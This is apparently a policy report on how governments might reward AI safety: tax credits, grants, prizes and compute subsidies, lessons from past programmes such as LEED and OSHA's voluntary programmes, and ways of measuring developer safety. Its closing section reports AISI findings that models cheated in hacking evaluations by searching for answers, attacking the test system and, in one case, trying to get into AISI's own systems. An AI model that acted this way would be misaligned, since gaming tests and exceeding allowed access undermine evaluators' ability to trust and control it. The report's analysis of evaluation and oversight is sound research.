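Last year's spending is also a poor guide to what a fast-growing developer would have spent without the credit. If a developer doubled every budget, its safety spending would rise from $100 million to $200 million with no change in its priorities, and the treasury would pay it $25 million.

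Congress could instead reward safety spending above a fixed share of a developer's total research budget, say 5%. An extra dollar of safety spending would then earn almost the full 25 cents, and a developer that kept its safety share at 5% as it grew would earn nothing. But a developer already at 10% would receive money for what it does now, and one at 1% might be unable to reach the threshold. The general research credit had a similar option from 1998 to 2008, based on research spending as a share of sales. The Congressional Research Service notes that this share varied so much among companies that some would get no incentive under such a rule.

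### Developers with no tax to reduce

A tax credit does little for a developer that owes no tax. Companies with losses cannot use the general research credit in the year they earn it, though they can carry it forward for up to 20 years. Profitable companies can use credits to offset only part of their tax. Under the formula described by the Congressional Research Service (2026), a corporation that owes $100 million in ordinary income tax can use business credits to cut that by at most about $75 million.

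A developer with large losses may go years without owing much income tax, so it might have to wait to use a tax credit. A $10 million credit that it could use only after five years would be worth $6.2 million today at a 10% discount rate. Anthropic's prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but the loss on its tax return may be much smaller because tax law treats some accounting charges differently.

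If the credit covers only spending above last year's level, the delay in using credits could remove the incentive entirely. Suppose a developer saves up its credits and uses them all in its first profitable year. An extra dollar of research this year adds 25 cents in credits, but it also raises next year's baseline, which reduces next year's credits by 25 cents. Since the developer would use both years' credits at the same time, the two amounts would cancel out and the extra dollar would earn no net credit.

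Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that operate at a loss. With a refundable credit, the government pays cash to a company that owes no tax. With a transferable one, the company sells the credit to another taxpayer, probably at a discount. Either change would make the credit close to a grant that officials award by formula. Without such a change, the credit would favour a developer like Google, whose parent company has large profits from other businesses, over one that sells only AI.

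### What the general research credit bought

Studies disagree about how much extra research the US research tax credit buys. GAO's 1989 review estimated that the credit cost $7 billion between 1981 and 1985 and led to between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of extra research, which GAO later put at 15 to 36 cents per dollar of lost revenue. A survey of the evidence by Hall and van Reenen found about a dollar of research per dollar of lost revenue. *Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* (Gupta, Schmidt and Hwang, 2011) estimated $2.08 for companies that qualified after the 1989 reform.

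The higher figure after the reform fits the idea that a better baseline strengthens the incentive. But Gupta and colleagues compared the late 1980s with the early 1990s, when companies had other reasons to do more research, especially in technology. A low figure would not prove that the credit failed either, because research can benefit the public by much more than it costs, as GAO pointed out in 1989.

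Congress has had little success in limiting the research tax credit to new research. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) found that a substantial part of the credit was a windfall for research that companies would have done anyway. In 2005 the credit cut the price of additional research by about 7% on average, with incentives for individual companies ranging from zero to 13%. The Congressional Research Service puts the average effective rate at 8.2% today and concludes that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit on all research would. A credit for AI safety would have to identify new research and also distinguish safety research from other research.

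The effective rate matters because companies do more research when it costs them less. Older studies found that a 1% cut in the cost of research led to about 1% more of it, while recent ones found an increase of 2% to 4%. If safety research responded the same way, an effective price cut of 25% would raise a $100 million budget by $25 million on the older estimate and by $50 million at the low end of the newer range. A flat credit would cost the treasury about $31 million in the first case and $38 million in the second. The 2.3% price cut from the moving baseline would raise the budget by only $2.3 million to $4.6 million.

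The Congressional Research Service also calculates the rate that research's benefits to others would justify. The best flat rate is 14% if the return to society is twice the return to the company, 21% if it is four times as large, and 26.6% if it is 20 times as large. Research on preventing misuse or loss of control plausibly belongs at the high end, while research that makes a chatbot more reliable probably doesn't.

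A tax credit lets developers choose their own projects, and they choose the most profitable ones, such as privacy research that customers already want. A narrower list of qualifying fields would lead to less research overall but more of the kind that companies neglect.

Some of the money might also raise salaries instead of paying for more work. Wages made up about 70% of the spending that companies claimed under the general credit in 2014. If there are few experienced safety researchers, developers receiving the credit may bid against one another for the same people. Higher pay could attract more researchers over time, but some would come from universities and independent institutes, and the public would lose the work they did there.

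### How much research would be relabelled

The best evidence on relabelling comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that cuts a company's income tax rate to 15% if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. Since 2008, when the ordinary rate became 25%, that share has been 3% for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones.

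Many companies reported research spending at or just above the thresholds. Companies in China report research as part of their administrative expenses, and tax records show that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which suggests that companies had relabelled ordinary costs as research. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of the research reported by companies that responded to the programme was relabelled. The estimated share ranged from about 4% for companies near the bottom of the distribution to 42% for those near the top. Companies with few good research opportunities relabelled the most.

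The programme also increased actual research by 16.4% at the median company that responded to it. A government can therefore lose a good deal of money to relabelling and still get some of the additional research it wanted.

Chen and colleagues also compared the programme with a credit like the American one. If no companies relabelled, the credit would be much cheaper for each unit of real research. If companies relabelled 24% of their reported research under both policies, the credit would be more expensive, at 4.13 on the study's measure of cost compared with 2.5 for the Chinese tax cut. This is because auditors can concentrate on the companies that claim the tax cut, but would have to spread their effort over every company that claims a general credit. The two policies would cost the same if relabelling under the credit fell to about 14%.

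So few companies train frontier AI models that the IRS could examine every claim for the credit, although the agency's capacity is a concern. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Keeps Focus on R&D Tax Credit Even as Agency Staff Shrinks* (2026) reported that the IRS was still giving priority to the general research credit after a significant cut in its workforce. Narotzki adds that tax officials may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

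Safety research is also harder to separate from other research than research is from office costs. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and more useful. A developer could honestly describe much of that work as safety research and claim the credit for something it had to do anyway to sell the product.

Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection to subsidising safety research, but thinks developers have little reason to cheat. They already spend as much as they want on capability, so Arbel argues that it would be irrational to risk their reputation on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But a developer can relabel work without an elaborate scheme or any change in its spending. In the example above, an accountant who reclassified $30 million of product testing as safety research would earn the developer $7.5 million. The developer would risk its reputation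 only if outsiders could tell that the work was not safety research.

### Do rich companies need a subsidy?

Arbel argues that a subsidy can change where an AI company spends its next dollar, even if the company can raise billions for computing power and does not need public money to hire safety researchers. OpenAI had the money to keep its promise to give its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but by Arbel's account it gave the team only 1% to 2%.

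A research director with $10 million of computing time might have to choose between a project to improve the model's abilities, worth $14 million to the company, and a safety project worth $12 million. A 25% credit would add $2.5 million to the value of the safety project, making it the better choice at $14.5 million, however wealthy the company is. But if the capability project were worth $30 million, the director would still choose it. With the moving baseline, the credit would add only about $230,000, which is too little to change even the first decision.

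OpenAI's case supports Arbel's reply only in part. It shows that the company had a choice, but a company that breaks a public promise in order to keep its computing power must value that power highly, perhaps too highly for a 25% discount to change its decision. The credit would also have to reach the research director who makes the decision. If it lowers the company's tax bill but leaves the safety team's budget unchanged, the director has no reason to choose differently.

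Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged pharmaceutical companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Those companies were rich too, but treatments for rare diseases had too few customers. The law gave the companies seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease, and a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress later cut to a quarter. Regulators have since approved hundreds of orphan drugs.

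The number of approvals doesn't show how many the tax credit caused, because companies received the credit and the protection from competition together, and medical science advanced in the same decades. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), by the economist Wesley Yin, found a sustained increase in new clinical trials for the more common rare diseases but a more limited effect for the rarest. This suggests that a credit works best where some market already exists. By that reasoning, an AI credit would do more for reliability than for protection against catastrophes that no customer pays to prevent.

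Orphan drugs are also easier to define. A company must show regulators that a disease is rare before it can claim the credit, and it must prove that the drug works before it can sell it. Even so, critics complain that companies divide common diseases into narrow categories to qualify. According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel concede that AI safety has no comparable measure of success, but argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They would start with broad categories of spending that auditors can verify and refine them later. That is a reasonable way to start a small programme, but companies can most easily relabel other spending as safety spending when the categories are broad.

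### Paying for research directly

With a grant, officials rather than the developer choose the project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and charitable funders. The project offered researchers up to £1 million each and access to cloud computing for work on making AI systems behave as their operators intend. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the backers.

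Grants to universities and independent institutes are more likely than a tax credit to pay for additional research, because many of these researchers couldn't do the work without the money. Some could, though, and if charities would have funded half the projects anyway, £15 million in grants would buy only £7.5 million of extra research. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the US government should support research on AI reliability and security. The Congressional Research Service offers some general evidence for public funding, reporting that government research outside defence seems to bring higher returns to society than private research.

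Outside researchers often lack access to the most capable models, and developers can ignore their findings. A grant programme also needs expert reviewers, who may take months to approve a project, and the models can change in that time. Giving grants to developers instead would solve the access problem, but they might have done the work anyway.

### Paying for results

A prize lets contestants choose their own methods. Suppose a government offers $10 million for a tool that detects hidden sabotage in software written by AI, and five equally matched teams compete. Each has a 20% chance of winning, so each can justify spending up to $2 million. The government could get up to $10 million of research for the prize money, and it would pay nothing if every team failed. But the teams have to fund their own work, which favours companies over universities, and $10 million is a small sum to a frontier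 developer.

Prizes suit narrow problems with hidden tests better than general goals such as a trustworthy model. In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and awarded $4 million to the team whose system was best at finding and repairing software flaws. The organisers had planted many of the flaws, so they could count how many each system found. But nobody can plant every way a future model might deceive its operators, and a team that knew the test could train its system to pass only that test.

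A purchase guarantee offers a market instead of a single payment. Arbel points to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer could invest in production knowing it had a buyer for a successful vaccine, and the public would not have had to pay for the doses if the vaccine had failed.

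A government could make a similar promise to buy, for example, data-centre equipment that keeps thieves from copying a model. If development costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile for a company only if success would bring in more than $40 million after production costs. A guarantee could provide that income, but it adds little if banks and cloud companies would have bought the equipment anyway. The government must also specify in advance what the product has to do. It could do this for a vaccine because regulators already knew how to test one. It may be able to do so for some security equipment, but not yet for a model that will never try to evade control.

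### Paying with computing power

Subsidised computing addresses a shortage that safety researchers have complained about. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's safety team, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Computing time is also easier to monitor than money, since the data centre can record who used it and for how long.

Those records don't show what the recipient did with its other machines. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for safety research and the government lends it another 1,000 for the same purpose. The developer could run its existing safety work on the government's chips and use its own chips to make its models more powerful. Every borrowed chip would be doing safety work, but the total amount of safety research would be unchanged, and the developer would have 1,000 more chips for capability research. The subsidy would then be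 the general discount on computing that, in the model by Jensen and colleagues, can make a disaster more likely.

A government could require the developer to keep its own 1,000 chips on safety research, but it would then need to inspect all of the developer's computing, not just the subsidized part. A university laboratory with no chips of its own has none to shift to other work, so almost all the computing time it receives for safety research can support studies it could not otherwise have done.

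## What happened when governments rewarded safer or greener firms before?

No government has yet rewarded AI developers for safety on a large enough scale to show whether it works. But since the 1980s, various programmes have rewarded builders, computer makers, factories and other firms for being safer, greener or better run. In some, public bodies bought the better product and hoped private customers would follow, as when the US government bought safer cars. In others, a regulator or awarding body gave good performers publicity or fewer inspections.

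| Programme | Period | What a firm could gain | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green public buildings in California | City policies up to 2008 | City building contracts | The non-profit body that runs the rating |
| Energy Star computers | Federal order of 1993 | Sales to federal agencies, and a logo | Manufacturers themselves, at first |
| "C2 by '92" | 1987 to the 1990s | Sales to federal agencies | Government security evaluators |
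| Voluntary Protection Programs | Since 1982 | No routine safety inspections, and a flag | The regulator, helped by staff from member sites |
| Performance Track | 2000 to 2009 | Fewer inspections, lighter reporting, publicity | The regulator, mostly on paper |
| Responsible Care | Since the late 1980s | Public trust | Nobody outside the industry, at first |
| Baldrige award | Since 1987 | A presidential award with no cash | Volunteer examiners |

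A firm that wins a reward may already have been safer or greener before the programme began, so its good record isn't evidence that the programme worked. The useful comparison is with similar firms that took no part.

### Green public buildings

The best evidence that public buying can influence a private market comes from California. In the 2000s, some cities there required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a rating for environmentally friendly buildings run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether private developers also adopted the standard, though they were free to ignore it.

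Cities with these policies were larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities by population and by the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. The resulting 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one also had similar levels of income and education. Each year a policy had been in force was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, roughly 30% of the matched cities' average total of 7.4 by 2008. It was also associated with about 0.56 more registrations of the city governments' own buildings, so there were nearly four extra private registrations for each extra public one.

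Officials who wanted green public buildings might also have given green developers faster permits, which would make the purchasing rule look more effective than it was. Simcoe and Toffel therefore looked at 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one, since faster permits in one city can't explain an increase in the next. Private registrations in these neighbouring cities were also higher than in matched cities elsewhere, by 0.15 a year, or 12% of the average total.

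The likely explanation is that city contracts gave architects and contractors a reason to study for the LEED exam, and private developers could then hire them. Before that, few professionals would study for it without clients who wanted green buildings, and few developers would attempt a green building without experienced architects. The number of accredited professionals rose by 22% of its average in cities with a policy and by 10% in neighbouring cities. The policies didn't have more effect in greener cities, as they should have if they had worked mainly by making people aware of LEED.

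When Simcoe and Toffel compared changes over time within cities, the effect on LEED registrations in cities with policies was positive but too imprecise to rule out zero, while the effect in neighbouring cities remained clear. A registration only declares that a developer intends to seek certification, and the study didn't measure energy use. A building can earn LEED points for something as cheap as a bicycle rack. The policies probably led more developers to seek the rating, but how much they helped the environment is less certain.

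Conditions were also unusually favourable. Government accounts for about a quarter of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more, while the extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where governments buy little, private customers gain little or the standard is already mature.

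### Energy Star computers

Energy Star began in 1992 as an agreement between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and computer makers. A manufacturer could use the logo if its machines switched to a low-power mode when idle. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992) reported that computers then used about 5% of the electricity in US commercial buildings.

In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy energy-efficient computer equipment. The order's stated rationale, in the Federal Register's *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), was that the government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment and could greatly speed up the market for efficient models. From 18 October that year, new federal microcomputers, monitors and printers had to meet the Energy Star requirements, according to *Specifying energy efficiency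 to stimulate the market*. EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* reported that by July 1994 buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying products from all the major manufacturers.

The products appeared quickly, but there is no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 2,000 would have appeared without the order. Manufacturers had started to join before it, and they were already developing power-saving features to extend laptop battery life. The order probably helped, because these features were cheap and manufacturers had little reason to leave them out of the machines they sold to everyone else.

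Manufacturers originally decided for themselves whether their products qualified for the Energy Star label. In 2010 GAO investigators submitted 20 fictitious products and obtained the label for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The EPA then began to require independent testing. The label also didn't guarantee savings in use. A 2003 night-time survey of offices by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that most desktop computers left on were not in low-power mode, which meant many offices had bought a power-saving feature they did not use.

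### The market for secure computers

The US government had less success with computer security. In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book after its cover colour. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) devotes an appendix to them. The grades ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system made each user log in individually, controlled who could open which files, and recorded what users did. Higher grades added strict controls for military secrets and stronger proof that the design worked.

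A 1987 federal policy tried to create demand for secure computer products. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", government computers that held classified or sensitive information and had users with different access rights were supposed to offer C2 protection by 1992. Officials hoped that vendors would build secure products for the government and then sell them to businesses too.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes evaluation as slow and costly for vendors. Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, about two months after Microsoft had finished the next version, and the rating covered only computers with no network connection. Agencies that wanted current products often bought unrated ones, so a vendor that had paid for an evaluation might gain nothing over a rival that hadn't.

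Private demand was also weak, especially for the higher grades. The criteria focused on keeping secrets, but businesses worried more about fraud, errors and systems that stopped working. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent years on a system intended for grade A1 and cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers.

The policy may still have helped spread basic protections. Major vendors built individual logins, file permissions and activity records into their ordinary operating systems. But companies that shared computers among many employees wanted those features anyway, and there is no group of similar vendors outside the policy's reach to compare these vendors with.

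### Voluntary Protection Programs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections, but still inspects them after deaths, serious injuries or complaints. Arbel offers the programmes as a model for AI because members' injury rates are about 50% below their industry averages.

The entry rules alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose an industry has ten worksites with injury rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, for an average of 5.5. If OSHA admits the five sites with below-average rates, their average will be 3, or 45% below the industry's, before the programme has prevented any injuries.

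The actual rules also let a site qualify partly by luck. Coglianese and Nash explain in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* that a site's three-year injury rate has to be below its industry's average for only one of the previous three years. A small employer can also leave out the worst of its last four years, which lowers its rate without making anyone safer.

To tell whether the programme makes sites safer or attracts sites that were already safer, OSHA would need to follow similar sites inside and outside it over time. In 2004 GAO urged the agency to find ways of assessing its voluntary programmes before expanding them. OSHA commissioned a Gallup study, but it covered only members, and few of them replied. GAO's *OSHA’s Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) judged the results unreliable and found that OSHA had planned no other evaluation. Meanwhile, the programme had grown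 from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

The injury rates themselves are doubtful. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) compared the rates in 63 of OSHA's site evaluations with those in the employers' own annual reports. In 38 cases they differed by more than half. The auditors chose the 63 evaluations by judgment rather than at random, so the share of errors across the programme could be higher or lower. Employers also have an incentive to record fewer injuries, since they can lose their membership if their rate is high. OSHA's evaluation of injury rates in 2021, *Voluntary Protection Programs*, still relied on members' annual self-evaluations.

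OSHA checks applicants fairly thoroughly, with a visit that usually lasts about four days, but has been reluctant to expel members. The Inspector General found that 13% of 1,834 members had above-average injury rates or citations for serious, wilful or repeated violations, and most of them stayed in the programme. OSHA's rules allowed a site with a high injury rate to remain for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure of safety and that the vast majority of members had exemplary systems.

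Some members had safety records that are hard to reconcile with a programme for model workplaces. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that one had an injury rate four times its industry's average. GAO looked at 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008, and Coglianese and Nash note that 17 of them kept their membership. One had three separate fatalities. By 2015, 33 years into the programme, OSHA had expelled 31 sites and asked another 13 to leave because of their injury rates.

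Even if the programme only identified safer workplaces, it could be useful because inspectors could spend their time elsewhere. That benefit depends on choosing the right sites and noticing when they become less safe. There is no good evidence that non-members became safer in order to join, and members make up only about 0.03% of US workplaces.

### Performance Track

The EPA modelled Performance Track on OSHA's programme and called it a "flagship". According to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), officials repeatedly claimed that it attracted top environmental performers and led them to do much more than the law required. To join, a facility needed a system for managing its environmental effects, a good compliance record, evidence of past improvements and goals for future ones. It chose its own goals from categories the EPA set.

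The agency had no way to know whether members were top performers. It admitted 75% of applicants without visiting them first, and the 29-page application didn't compare a facility with others in its industry. Over the programme's life, officials made about 250 visits to its 783 members.

Later comparisons suggest that most members were decent but not outstanding. The EPA's Inspector General found that 22 of 27 facilities released less toxic pollution than their industry's average, but 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. Coglianese and Nash found that accepted applicants released less toxic pollution than rejected ones, so the screening had some value, though other measures of pollution showed no clear difference.

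The researchers compared five members with five facilities that had never applied, pairing them by industry and similar compliance history, to find out what set members apart. Nearly all ten had reduced their toxic releases, though five pairs are too few to detect a modest difference in pollution. The main difference was that managers at member facilities, and their bosses, cared more about public recognition and contact with outsiders. Coglianese and Nash call these facilities "extroverts". A survey of facilities in four industries also found that members sought outside opinions more often.

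The members' managers said joining was easy because they already did most of what the programme required. Much of the improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway, but the EPA still credited all of it to the programme, including 2.87 billion gallons of water saved. The Inspector General sampled 30 members and found that only two had met all their goals. The EPA replied that the goals were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of them.

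The EPA closed the programme in 2009, after critical press coverage. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* judged the programme's concepts, design and implementation a mixed success, but said the EPA should still look for new approaches to complement regulation. Coglianese and Nash called the model "a poor substitute for the conventional regulatory system".

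Their main reason is that generous programmes tend to stay small. Officials who offer a valuable reward fear embarrassment if it goes to an undeserving firm, so they make it harder to earn, and most firms then decide it isn't worth the trouble. SunWise, an EPA programme on sun safety that required little more than a completed form, had about 13,000 members. Eight firms joined Sustainable Futures, which offered chemical companies faster regulatory review in return for days of training and changes to how they developed products.

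Having few members would matter less in frontier AI, where a programme could cover most of the industry with a handful of developers. But one developer refusing to join would matter much more than one factory staying out of Performance Track did.

### Responsible Care and the Baldrige award

Chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care program after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main US trade association required its members to commit to codes on pollution, accident prevention and community relations. In its early years the program had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel companies that ignored the codes.

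*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that US plants must report by law. Members tended to pollute more than non-members of similar size in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. Such programmes may appeal most to companies with a reputation to repair, and if nobody checks members' performance, joining can protect them from pressure to change.

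Later research complicates that result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But their companion study found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One explanation is that the programme worked best where companies already had a reason to act. An accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours.

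Arbel proposes modelling an AI safety medal on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which rewards good management in general. He cites a 2011 study by the economists Albert Link and John Scott, which estimated that the award's benefits were about 820 times its costs. Link and Scott did the study for the government agency that runs the award, and relied on applicants' own estimates of what the programme was worth to them. Ten years earlier, they had put the ratio at 207 to 1.

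Even if the award had caused only a tenth of the claimed benefits, the ratio would still be 82 to 1. The more serious problem is that organisations chose to apply and then estimated their own gains, with no similar group of non-applicants for comparison. In 1997, Hendricks and Singhal did compare winners of various quality awards with similar firms, and found that the winners' profits grew faster. This suggests good quality management raises profits, though better-run companies may simply be more likely to win awards.

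The Baldrige programme has the advantage of publishing its criteria, so companies that never apply can use them too. But the benefits Link and Scott counted were mostly lower costs and more satisfied customers, which companies want anyway, so the 820 to 1 figure is not evidence that an award would encourage precautions against misuse.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Government purchasing most clearly helped a product spread when private customers had their own reasons to want it. Landlords could charge more for green buildings, and offices could save electricity, but few businesses wanted protections designed for military secrets. Government purchases of AI are therefore more likely to spread reliability and data security than safeguards against misuse. An agency could require misuse safeguards in its own contracts, but it should not count on other customers to do the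 same.

Suppliers also need a quick and affordable way to qualify. A LEED certificate applied to a building that would stand for decades, but by the time Microsoft got its C2 rating, it had already replaced the version that was rated. AI developers release new models every few months, so an evaluation that takes a year would repeat the mistake of the Orange Book. An agency could reduce the delay by testing only what has changed in each update and running a full evaluation at longer intervals. But the alarm clock shows that a label may prove nothing if getting it takes almost no money or effort.

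Governments also have to follow their own purchasing policies. Californian cities did build more certified buildings after adopting their policies, which gave architects a reason to train. But federal agencies weakened "C2 by '92" by buying unrated products. Officials will be tempted to make similar exceptions when the most capable AI model fails a safety requirement. If developers expect those exceptions, they have little reason to spend money on qualifying.

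California's experience suggests that public contracts could also help train testers. If agencies paid for independent tests of the AI models they bought, more people would learn to do this testing, and banks and hospitals could then hire them. This could help even if government sales were too small to influence developers directly. It would work only if private buyers wanted the tests and the testers' skills applied to more than one agency's requirements.

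OSHA and the EPA ran recognition programmes that praised members as the best without showing that they were, and neither agency could show how much its programme had improved them. A regulator could avoid these problems by collecting the same information about firms that don't apply as about members, checking it independently and withdrawing the reward promptly when a firm's record gets worse. Collecting information on all frontier AI developers is practical because there are so few, although those outside the programme might refuse to provide it unless the law required them to.

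A government that wants to know whether its reward works should also plan a comparison before introducing it. It could introduce a safety preference in some agencies a year before others, then compare which models the two groups buy and how many failures they report. The government would learn whether the preference improved what agencies bought, but it would learn less about the effect on developers, because they sell the same models to both groups and there are too few developers to split into two groups.

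## Can a government tell which developers are safer?

A government needs a way to measure safety before it can compare developers or reward the safer ones. Officials can choose from several measures, from forms that suppliers fill in to outside inspections, but none covers everything a government would want to reward. Developers can also improve their results on most of these measures without making their models safer.

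### Asking the supplier

The cheapest way to learn about an AI product is to ask the company that sells it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, does this with a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

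Buyers wanted to use the FactSheet to check for risks, but suppliers often treated it as marketing or a formality. Many answers left out the details of design, testing and oversight that a buyer would need. Suppliers had reason to be vague because rivals and lawyers can read a public FactSheet. The coalition mainly checks whether suppliers answered every question, not whether their answers are accurate.

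The suppliers interviewed had at most 200 employees and sold finished applications, so the study is only indirect evidence about frontier developers. But awarding points for good answers would give any company a stronger reason to leave out bad news. A developer that looked hard for faults and described ten of them could score worse than one that never looked. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work better as the start of a conversation, where the buyer can ask for evidence or arrange a test.

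Some buyers run their own trials. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 trials in San Antonio, where some systems trained on closed campuses in distant cities failed in the field. A trial can reveal that kind of failure, but not how a model would respond to someone trying to build a weapon.

### Reading the developer's safety policy

Officials could also compare the safety policies that the largest developers already publish. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 policy by strength, from those that merely allow an action to those that require it. The policy requests tests in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) but does not require any. OpenAI's chief executive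 appoints the internal group that advises on safety, can reject its advice and can decide without consulting it. A board committee oversees those decisions.

This is a strict standard, because a company can always waive a policy it wrote for itself. The analysis also covers only the text, and a developer may do more than its policy requires. But an official who gave points for the policy would rely on the same text, which developers can rewrite. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

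California's frontier AI law, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), so merely having a framework no longer distinguishes one large developer from another. Specific promises carry the most legal risk, as they do in suppliers' statements under California's March order, so developers have a reason to write vaguely. A government could counter this by giving points only for commitments an auditor could check, such as a named test before every release.

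### Company scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave grades, which the institute converted to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0) and averaged.

The table shows overall scores and the grades in two of the areas. "Extreme risks" is the index's "existential safety" area, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

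| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Extreme risks | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F | No |

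The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also directly helps a company's rating, because it counts as an indicator and gives the experts more evidence to credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information.

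The index probably separates companies that have a serious safety programme from those that don't, but it is much less reliable for companies with similar scores. If five experts graded an area and one marked Google DeepMind a single step lower, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.01, and a government that rewarded every company above 2.0 would then exclude it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI equals about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the size of the error that changed the winner in the tax agency's tender. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether that lead is larger than the disagreement among the experts.

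A public buyer would also struggle to justify using some of the indicators. Companies gain credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and the experts consider each company's position on AI regulation and its work for armed forces. An advocacy group can grade companies on these things, but a government that copied the index would reward political agreement along with safety.

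### Benchmark tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. It is cheap to run, and every developer faces the same test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely the models' safety results correlated with that score.

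Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general capability. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Royall includes it among the promising advances for public buyers. Buyers benefit from a model that gets facts right, but a reward for high scores on this test would mostly pay developers to make their models more capable, which they do anyway. In tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models usually had more of that knowledge, so a reward for having little of it could favour a weak model over one with better safeguards.

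Researchers have since tried to separate safety from ability. The MASK benchmark, published in 2025, records a model's answer under neutral conditions, then pressures it to answer differently. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a developer can't expect to improve its score just by building a bigger model. This makes MASK a better basis for a reward than TruthfulQA.

As with a prize, a developer could still train its model only to pass a published test. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often.

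### Government tests and models that recognise them

Governments can design secret tests and ask developers for early access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does both. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden code in a simulated environment without breaking certain rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some exercises. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the system running the test. In one exercise that was impossible because of a setup mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

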